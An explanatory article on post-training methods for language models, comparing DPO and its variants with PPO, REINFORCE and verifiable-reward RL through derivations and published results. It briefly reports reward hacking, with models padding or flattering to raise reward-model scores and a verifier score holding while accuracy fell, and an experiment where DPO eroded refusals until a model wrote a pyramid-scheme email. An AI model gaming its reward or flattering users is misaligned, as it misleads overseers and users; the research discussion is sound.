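# Preference tuning or reinforcement learning: how AI researchers argue over training methods, and how to choose for a task

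## What the three training methods are and what people dispute

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a language model after it has learned to predict text. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often use both on the same model, but researchers still argue over which works better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shaped much of the current argument by showing how to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning.

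Pretraining comes before any of these methods. A network reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts its weights to predict the next one. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject, Lambert uses the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was" as an example. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and dates in office and stops.

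That further training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate them, token by token. Imitation can teach a model a lot, but it has limits. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on a handful of processors, describes teaching a model to use a search engine from thousands of expert sessions. The model learned to write tidy queries but not when to search again. Given a real question, it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway, although its training data included hundreds of examples of people searching twice.

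We can treat the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Post-training moves probability from some responses to others, and someone or something has to decide which responses should gain it.

A comparison is often the easiest judgment to collect. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One response describes the Apollo program culminating in a landing, while the other describes people building a special rocket, walking around and coming home safely. Most readers could quickly pick the better one but would struggle to write down the rule they used. A preference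 pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

A pair records who won but not by how much. The usual bridge from wins to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only when compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt. The formula also assumes that everyone judges quality on the same scale, so it treats disagreement between annotators with different tastes as noise.

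With a reward in hand, the obvious aim is to push the policy's average reward as high as it will go. Developers hold back, because the reward is usually an estimate, and a policy that trains hard against an estimate tends to end up where the estimate is wrong. So they keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model (typically the one that came out of SFT), and charge the policy for moving away from it. The shared objective is to

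maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model has about 0.23 subtracted from its reward. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can score accurately and stops it from collapsing into one high-scoring answer.

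People who disagree about methods mostly agree about this objective. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that all the methods of learning from preferences would in theory reach the same best policy if the data covered every possible response and computation were infinite. Neither condition is ever met, so the choice of method affects the policy that training produces.

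### The three methods

Direct preference tuning trains the policy on preference pairs with a single loss, the quantity that training reduces. The best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each response in a pair, DPO computes the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Training raises this ratio for the chosen response relative to the rejected one, most strongly when the ratios put the two in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model because, as Rafailov and colleagues derive from the shared objective, the policy's own probabilities can take its place. In its original form, DPO also generates no text during training. A developer needs a file of pairs and two copies of the model.

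Reinforcement learning with a reward model uses the same pairs differently. The developer first trains a second model to give each response a numerical score, choosing its weights so that the Bradley-Terry probabilities fit the recorded choices. Then the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update rule, classically PPO, makes the high-scoring responses more likely while the KL penalty limits that shift. Lambert traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model. The method is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although much of the feedback now comes from other models. It is attractive because the reward model can grade responses that no person has read, but this also causes problems. Lambert lists padding and flattery among the habits that can raise the score while the answers get worse.

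Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests on the code. A right response typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The rest of the training loop is mostly unchanged, though it now often uses GRPO, an update rule that compares each response with the average of its group. According to Lambert, the name comes from the Tülu 3 project in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular a year later. A verifier can't be swayed by flattery, but it can check the wrong thing. Verma reports a run in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while accuracy on exact answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

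### Three choices that the names run together

Each of these names refers to a combination of choices. "DPO" usually means preference pairs, responses collected before training began, and a loss that compares two responses at a time. "RLVR" means a verifier, new responses at every step, and a different kind of update. If RLVR beats DPO on a mathematics test, nobody can tell from that result alone which of these three differences mattered.

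In the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain that much of the literature still sorts methods by historical label and compares them by the form of their objective. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, had already offered a remedy. It breaks SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO into a source of data, a source of reward, and an algorithm that turns the reward into the size of each update.

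The training signal can come from pairs that people have marked, from a reward model or from a verifier, and these are easier to convert into one another than you might expect from their names. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran DPO on signals usually used for reinforcement learning. For ordinary chat prompts, they scored several responses with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. For mathematics, they paired a response that the verifier had passed with one that it had failed. They skipped problems where the responses were all right or all wrong, because they couldn't form a pair.

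Training methods also differ in where the responses come from. In offline training, they all exist before training starts. In online training, the current model writes them at each step. Semi-online training falls between the two, with responses written by a copy of the model that is refreshed occasionally. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this range with a number s, the number of training updates between refreshes. Online training has s = 1, and offline training has s = ∞ because the copy is never refreshed. They also tried 5, 10 and 100. These terms are sometimes confused with on-policy and off-policy. Zhao and colleagues call training on-policy when the current model wrote the responses and off-policy when they came from elsewhere, including an earlier version of the same model. A recently refreshed dataset can therefore be off-policy without being offline.

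In reinforcement learning with a reward model, no person looks at the new responses. As Tajwar and colleagues note, the scores come from a model that learned from old comparisons.

The remaining difference is in how the methods update the model. A contrastive loss, such as DPO's, compares two responses and widens the gap between them. A policy gradient, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, weights each response by its reward, usually after subtracting a baseline, so that responses above the baseline become more likely and those below it less likely. The division isn't entirely clean. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites GRPO's objective for right-or-wrong rewards as a sum of contrasts between every correct response in the group and every incorrect one.

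GRPO is still not a kind of DPO, as a small counterexample in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) shows. If a group contains only two responses, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, their normalised scores in GRPO differ by 2.0. Adding two worse responses, with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, shrinks that difference to about 0.9. In DPO, the comparison between two responses does not depend on the other responses in the batch. The two updates are nonetheless closely related, which leaves less room for either to be superior than their separate names suggest.

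The signal, the source of responses and the update can be chosen separately. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, for example, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used preference tuning with an answer key as the signal. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school mathematics problems, checked the final answers against the known ones, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They then trained the model on these pairs using DPO plus an extra term that keeps the chosen response likely. They repeated the process with the updated model, for four rounds in all, and accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 81.6%.

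Conversely, reinforcement learning can use responses collected before training. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, built a policy gradient that can run entirely on such responses, and *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also starts from a fixed set of responses with rewards attached. *DeepSeekMath* originally paired GRPO with a learned reward model, although a verifier now seems the most natural pairing. The same paper lists DPO with a rule for checking answers.

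| Signal | Responses | Update | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference pairs | Offline | Contrastive loss | DPO as Rafailov and colleagues proposed it |
| Verifier | Semi-online | Contrastive loss | DPO with an extra term, Pang and colleagues |
| Verifier | Online | Contrastive loss | Online DPO on mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Reward model | Online | Policy gradient | GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* |
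| Verifier | Online | Policy gradient | GRPO on mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues |
| Verifier | Offline | Policy gradient | Tapered REINFORCE, Le Roux and colleagues |

Some combinations in this table are harder to make work than others. A plain policy gradient on old responses keeps penalizing a wrong response even after the policy has almost stopped producing it, and because a probability can always get closer to zero, the penalty can keep pushing it down indefinitely. Le Roux and colleagues found that this badly damaged accuracy as the policy moved away from its data, so their version phases out the penalty as a wrong response becomes unlikely. Online training mostly avoids the problem because it only penalizes responses that the policy still produces.

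### Method tribalism and the four positions

Method tribalism means backing a training method in general instead of asking what it does on a given task. The phrase is a description, not an established term or an accusation against particular researchers. A typical example is claiming that "DPO is as good as RL" without specifying a task, dataset or model.

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues wrote that practitioners were unsure whether they needed reinforcement learning, and whether the model in training should write the responses that people compare. Published results conflicted. Lambert, who has built models with DPO, estimates that it gives roughly 80% or more of the final performance for far less cost and effort. He thinks reinforcement learning generally performs better, but that the evidence is mixed.

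Defenders of direct preference tuning hold that preference pairs already contain the annotators' judgments, so a separate scorer and a sampling loop mostly add computation and new ways to fail. Defenders of reward-model RL reply that a policy needs feedback on its current mistakes, which a file of old responses may not contain, and that a reward model can provide this feedback without further work from annotators. Those who favour RLVR distrust the reward model. They argue that training will exploit any weaknesses it has, whereas a test suite fails broken code however well the model presents it.

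The remaining camp thinks the choice of training method is overrated and that the data and the pretrained model matter more. Lambert said in a talk that "base models determine the ceiling" and that the job of post-training has been to reach it. He left open whether much larger reinforcement learning runs teach the base model something new or only draw out what it already has.

A person can hold more than one of these views, and many of the arguments turn on the same few questions:

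- When reinforcement learning comes out ahead, is the update responsible, or would DPO have done as well on fresh responses?
- Did the comparison give each method the same data, computation and care in tuning?
- How far can checkable rewards reach into work that has no answer key, such as advice or fiction?
- Does the choice of algorithm still make much difference once the base model and the data are fixed?
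- Have developers really abandoned one method for another, or do they run several in sequence?

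## The case for training directly on preference pairs

Defenders of direct preference tuning have the same objective as those who use reinforcement learning, a high reward with a small KL divergence from the reference model. They think the usual method, training a separate reward model and then applying reinforcement learning, is unnecessarily indirect. The objective has an exact solution in theory, and Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train towards it directly.

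### How DPO follows from the shared objective

The derivation takes four steps, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course, works through line by line. The first finds the best possible policy for a given reward. If we write the KL divergence as an average and divide everything by β, maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average, over the policy's own responses, of

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

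If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would itself be a KL divergence, which is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match. The denominator doesn't sum to 1, so we divide it by its total, Z(x). The best policy is then

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference model with the probabilities of high-reward responses scaled up. Suppose the reference model gives response A on 80% of tries and response B on 20%, and B's reward is higher by 0.2. At β = 0.1, the odds of B over A are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the best policy gives B about 65% of the time. At β = 1, the penalty is stronger, and the best policy gives B only about 23% of the time.

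Nobody can compute this policy directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 responses of just 20 tokens.

The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

So if we know the best policy, we can work out the reward it is best for, up to a constant for each prompt. The first term, the implicit reward, is positive for responses that the policy makes more likely than the reference model does, and negative for those it makes less likely. This implicit reward is why Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

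The third step puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference between two rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β · log Z(x), and the term nobody could compute cancels. For the last step, we replace the unknown π* with the policy in training and ask for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With c for the chosen response, d for the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the loss for a pair is

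L = −log σ( β · log [π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x)] − β · log [π(d|x) / π_ref(d|x)] )

Its gradient shows what each update does:

∇L = −β · w · ( ∇log π(c|x) − ∇log π(d|x) )

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight w is σ applied to the difference between the rejected response's implicit reward and the chosen one's, with the chosen reward subtracted. It starts at 0.5, when the policy equals the reference model, approaches 1 for pairs the policy ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin, and falls towards 0 for pairs it ranks correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model's text could degenerate.

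They also proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a shift for each prompt that changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. DPO can therefore represent the same range of preferences as a separate Bradley-Terry reward model. The proof doesn't show what policy DPO will learn from a limited set of pairs. The KL penalty in the shared objective averages over everything the policy might write, whereas DPO's loss evaluates only the two responses in each pair.

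### What a developer gains

DPO's loss takes about four lines of code. Training needs two networks in memory, the policy and the reference model, while classic RLHF with PPO usually also keeps a reward model and a network that estimates the baseline. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its probabilities once, store them and unload the model, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. DPO has no text to generate and no reward model to retrain, so a developer can try a new dataset just by swapping the file of pairs and running the job again.

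These savings mattered a lot when DPO appeared in May 2023, because many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open. Lambert recalls that most "aligned" open models had only been through SFT. Even so, it was autumn before people found data and settings that made DPO work well.

Rafailov and colleagues argued that DPO produced better results as well as using less computation. In their most controlled test, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Across 22 runs of the competing methods with different settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. They then had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its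 best sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Human judges comparing the two directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO beat the human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

The third test, on dialogue, is weaker evidence. The only PPO model available for it did no better than the base model, so Rafailov and colleagues instead compared DPO with sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat that method. Overall, the results were good evidence that DPO, with almost no tuning, could compete with PPO on short tasks at up to 6 billion parameters. They didn't show how it would compare with a well-tuned PPO run on a larger model.

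### How the chosen response can become less likely

Suppose the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and gives the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −22. Both implicit rewards are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the log-probabilities have fallen to −21 and −30. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are now −0.1 and −0.8. Their difference is 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.668, so the loss has fallen to about 0.403.

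Training is going well by the only measure that DPO uses, but the chosen response is now 37% as likely as it was, and the rejected one is about 3,000 times less likely. The loss would have been the same if the chosen response's log-probability had risen to −13 and the rejected one's had stayed at −22.

Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it. Since the probabilities of all responses must sum to 1, any probability the pair loses goes to other responses, and the pair does not show which ones. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to the implicit reward not being normalised, which leaves the unseen responses unaccounted for. On this view, cancelling Z(x) made DPO practical but also removed the term that linked each pair to the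 model's other possible responses.

Displacement can be harmless, as when the probability moves to a paraphrase of the chosen response. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this benign and reserve "catastrophic" for cases where the probability moves to something much worse. Earlier explanations had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, long responses, training on many examples at once, or the SFT stage. To rule out most of these, Razin and colleagues ran a round of SFT, then 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with one pair of one-token answers, such as "No" preferred over "Never". Each prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement.

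OLMo-1B, a small open model, learned to avoid answering "Never" partly by answering "Yes". At one stage of training, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and its increase was among the three largest in all eight runs that trained stably.

The swing towards Yes in this often-cited example didn't last. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front, which is a different token with the same meaning. In Gemma-2B, the probability of No fell during training but finished well above where it started. Razin and colleagues report the largest fall between any two steps, so their headline numbers are from the worst point in each run. That point may still matter, because developers rarely train on the same pair 100 times.

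Training a model with DPO to prefer No to Never can make Yes more likely because of how the model scores tokens. A language model condenses the text so far into a vector and scores each possible next token by how well that token's own vector lines up with it. DPO pushes the condensed vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. When the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels out. As a toy example, let the first coordinate stand for how negative an answer is and the second for how mild it is, with No at (1, 0), Never at (1, −1) and Yes at (−1, 1). No minus Never is (0, 1), so the push doesn't favor negative answers. It raises the score of Yes, lowers that of Never and leaves that of No unchanged, so No loses probability whenever Yes is more likely than Never.

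This is consistent with the measurements in Gemma-2B, where the No-minus-Never direction has a component of length 0.16 along No and one of length 3.14 at right angles to No.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. It sums the model's internal vectors over the chosen response and over the rejected one, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen sum. They then trained models on sets of 512 pairs, grouped by score, from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labelled preferences. As predicted, the higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell. With the lowest-scoring pairs, it rose. Edit distance, which measures how much two texts differ, didn't predict the falls.

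### An attempt to teach refusals

The most worrying result comes from Razin and colleagues, who tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They took 435 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and trained on 85% of them. Each model wrote two responses to every request. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both responses got the same label, a reward model picked the winner.

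The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After one pass of DPO through the data, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out requests were similar. In one example, Llama had twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after being trained to prefer one of those refusals over the other.

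Nothing in the data rewarded being helpful, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop. But the setup favoured large changes, because Razin and colleagues trained on only about 370 pairs and chose the largest learning rate that kept training stable, 50 times the rate in their other DPO experiments. The experiment shows that DPO can reverse the behaviour it is supposed to teach, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, where the data are much more varied.

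They tried three remedies on the same task:

| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen responses, Gemma | Same, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO plus an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Drop prevented |
| DPO, the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Drop prevented, larger gain than with the SFT term |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | Drop prevented |

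The SFT term rewards the policy for keeping the chosen response likely, much like the extra term that Pang and colleagues used on mathematics problems. It stopped the displacement, but filtering raised refusal rates more, even though the chosen responses still became much less likely. Presumably the lost probability went to other refusals. A fall in the chosen response's log-probability is therefore weak evidence of a problem on its own, and a developer would learn more by sampling from the model and reading its responses.

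Filtering also discards most of the data. Keeping 5% left fewer than 20 pairs, and the benefit disappeared once Razin and colleagues kept more than 15%. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding hard pairs and proposes MixDPO, which keeps them and uses a curriculum, an ordering of the data by difficulty. On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO outperformed both DPO with an SFT term and DPOP, another loss with an added safeguard, though this comparison comes from the same paper. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but uses them only as hints about which direction is better, not as direct training examples for the loss.

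Another option is to collect pairs with a clearer contrast from the start. The failing pairs came from the model itself, which tends to write two similar answers, so fresh responses don't protect against displacement. The human-labelled pairs contrasted a clear refusal with clear compliance. Lambert describes a cheap way to get a similar contrast, called delta learning, in which the chosen response comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The open model Olmo 3 was trained using this method.

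Defenders of DPO can fairly reply that most users never encounter catastrophic displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* notes that DPO improves a model's output despite displacement, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably often benign in general instruction following. The risk seems highest when the two responses in a pair are nearly the same and a slightly different answer would be harmful.

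### What IPO, KTO and SimPO change

DPO's simplicity made it easy to modify, and dozens of variants followed. Three of the best known each change a different assumption.

IPO, short for identity preference optimization, deals with overconfidence. A typical dataset records one judgment per pair, so the data appear to show the chosen response winning 100% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a certain win requires an infinite difference in reward. DPO's loss accordingly keeps falling as the gap widens, with no point at which the gap is big enough. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that DPO dispenses with the reward model but still assumes that scores for single responses can stand in for comparisons. IPO works from the comparisons instead and gives the gap a fixed target:

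L = ( log [π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x)] − log [π(d|x) / π_ref(d|x)] − 1/(2τ) )²

Here τ takes the place of β, and at τ = 0.1 the target is 5. The gap in the worked example above is 7, so IPO would shrink it toward 5, while DPO would keep widening it.

A fixed target has a drawback because it is set relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can fit the IPO loss perfectly and still assign the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. At τ = 0.1, this happens whenever the reference model gave the rejected response more than about 150 times the probability of the chosen one. IPO doesn't prevent displacement either, because its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the gap. In the refusal experiment, IPO lowered the chosen responses' log-probabilities further than DPO did.

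SimPO, or simple preference optimization, changes the reward itself. DPO scores a response by comparing the policy with the reference model, but at generation time there is no reference model, only the policy's own probabilities. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains, DPO can therefore rank a pair correctly by implicit reward while the policy remains more likely to write the rejected response. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, multiplied by β, and requires the chosen response to win by a margin γ:

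L = −log σ( (β/|c|) · log π(c|x) − (β/|d|) · log π(d|x) − γ )

where |c| and |d| are the lengths in tokens. Averaging matters because every extra token lowers a response's total probability. A 20-token response at −20 has a higher total than a 40-token response at −30, but a lower average (−1 against −0.75).

SimPO also drops the reference model, which saves memory. *SimPO* (2024) acknowledges in a footnote that DPO could use as little memory if developers ran the reference model separately, as in Lambert's tip, though standard implementations did not. Without a reference model, however, nothing in the loss directly limits how far the policy drifts.

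Most products collect a thumbs up or down on a single response and rarely ask users to compare two. *KTO* (2024) introduced a loss that learns from these single-response labels instead of pairs. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO uses the same log-ratio as DPO, but compares each response with a baseline instead of with another response. Good and bad responses can carry different weights, and according to *MR-Align* (2025), which applied KTO to factual accuracy, treating them separately makes the method robust when one kind greatly outnumbers the other. In its developers' experiments, KTO matched or outperformed methods that train on pairs, but they still concluded that no single loss is best everywhere. Independent tests of the variants have given little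 reason to disagree.

### A good model but not the best one

None of these changes gives the policy feedback on responses outside its dataset. Lambert thinks this makes DPO's maximum performance slightly lower than that of online reinforcement learning. With DPO, the dataset and β determine the training target in advance, whereas an online method keeps sampling new responses and adjusting to feedback on them.

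In 2026 he judged that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. This is his opinion, not the result of a controlled comparison. He says DPO works well in "wonky, distillation-heavy recipes" such as Olmo's, in which a model has learned from the outputs of many different teachers, and he suspects that it does less in cleaner recipes. It still works in those, but most labs have enough engineers to run methods that can produce better models. A small team without those engineers may reasonably choose DPO.

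## The case for reinforcement learning with a learned reward model

Supporters of reward-model RL think that feedback on responses outside the dataset is worth the cost of a second model and a sampling loop.

### From preference pairs to PPO updates

Once annotators have compared pairs of responses from the SFT model, a copy of that model becomes the reward model. The developer swaps its last layer, which scored every possible next token, for one that turns the model's internal vector for the whole response into a single number, r. Training minimises

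−log σ( r(x, c) − r(x, d) )

This is DPO's loss with a learned score in place of the implicit reward.

From then on, the developer needs only prompts. Each response that the policy writes earns its score minus the KL penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

It is hard to tell from a single reward for a whole response which of its several hundred tokens helped. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) addresses this with a value network, which reads the prompt and the tokens so far and predicts the finished response's reward. If it predicts 0.4 halfway through and the response earns 0.9, the policy did better than expected from that point on. In the simplest version, the next token then gets an advantage, A, of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

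PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, within limits. Let f be a token's current probability divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. For each token, PPO maximises

min( f · A, clip(f, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds f between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, the objective grows until the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, then goes flat, so there is nothing to gain from pushing further on this batch. With A = −1, it goes flat once the probability has fallen by a fifth. If an update has moved the wrong way, and a bad token is now 1.5 times as likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the correction goes through in full. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from its own recent version, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the reference model over the whole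 run.

### REINFORCE, a simpler update

PPO is hard to tune, and its value network takes extra memory. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that much of PPO's machinery solves a problem that language models don't have. Reinforcement learning often starts from a random policy, where a single bad update can do a lot of damage. After pretraining and SFT, a language model has only a few plausible tokens at each step, so training is much steadier.

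They tested this by removing or adjusting parts of PPO. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. They also varied the setting that controls how much PPO relies on the value network's predictions instead of the response's final reward. The less PPO relied on the predictions, the more reward the policy got.

That left little reason to keep the value network. REINFORCE, a method from 1992, treats the whole response as one action and updates the policy by

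(R(x, y) − b) · ∇log π(y|x)

where the baseline b can be a running average of past rewards. A variant called RLOO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others. If three responses earn 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their baselines are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so the first gets an advantage of 0.6, the second 0 and the third −0.6. GRPO relies on a similar comparison.

Ahmadian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each policy's responses with reference responses from the dataset:

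| Method | Win rate, Reddit summaries (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia-6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO did best on every test, but PPO lost to DPO on both dialogue tests. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote responses averaging only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. This looks more like a failed run than a limit of the method. Someone using this table to compare RL with DPO could conclude that either is better, depending on whether they chose the row for RLOO or PPO.

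### What a separate scorer makes possible

Once trained, a reward model can grade responses to prompts that have no labelled pairs. Developers can also reuse the same model to guide reinforcement learning, pick the best of several responses without further training, or label new pairs for another round of DPO.

Developers can also combine a learned reward model with other signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning takes into account whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Developers can change the balance between these signals by adjusting their weights, whereas a DPO dataset has the balance built into its labels.

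A reward model is also easier to examine than a policy. A developer can give it two versions of an answer, one that flatters the user and one that doesn't, and see which scores higher before using it to train a policy.

### PPO against DPO in dialogue and code

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, start with an example that has just three possible responses. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C. The data consist of one pair, in which A beat B. DPO's loss on this pair is

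log( 1 + (π(B) / π(A))^β )

DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever B has zero probability, however the rest is divided. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, although C appears in neither the data nor the reference model's output. PPO can't learn this policy, because the KL penalty on C would be infinite. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward of a fitted reward model also minimises DPO's loss, but some policies minimise DPO's loss without maximising any such reward.

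The example is an extreme case of likelihood displacement. Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty would be large but finite. The proof also concerns which policies count as solutions, and training might not reach the bad ones. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, though, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23 for one response that wasn't in the data. The reward model had similar errors on missing responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting them.

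Xu and colleagues found that PPO did modestly better than DPO on dialogue. They trained Llama-2-7B on a public dataset of human preferences, and GPT-4 rated PPO's responses better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. PPO also beat an iterative form of DPO, in which a reward model labels the policy's own new responses, by 36% to 28%.

The difference was larger on a safety dataset. Starting from a policy trained on general instructions, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. Extra SFT on safe responses and stricter filtering of the pairs raised DPO to 95.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO, which trains on fresh responses, raised it to 99.9%, matching PPO on safety, but the model was still much less helpful than PPO's.

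The most striking results are on programming. APPS and CodeContests are sets of competition-style problems with tests that check each program:

| Training, Code Llama 34B | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

In the APPS figures, a problem counts as solved if at least one of five programs solves it. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten. A model trained with ordinary DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved no CodeContests problems and often wrote meaningless code.

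This table supports PPO with a verifier, since the reward was 10 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. People often cite it in favour of RLHF, but the experiment used no learned reward model. The advantage also depended on scale, since at 7 billion parameters PPO did slightly worse than SFT on all three levels of APPS.

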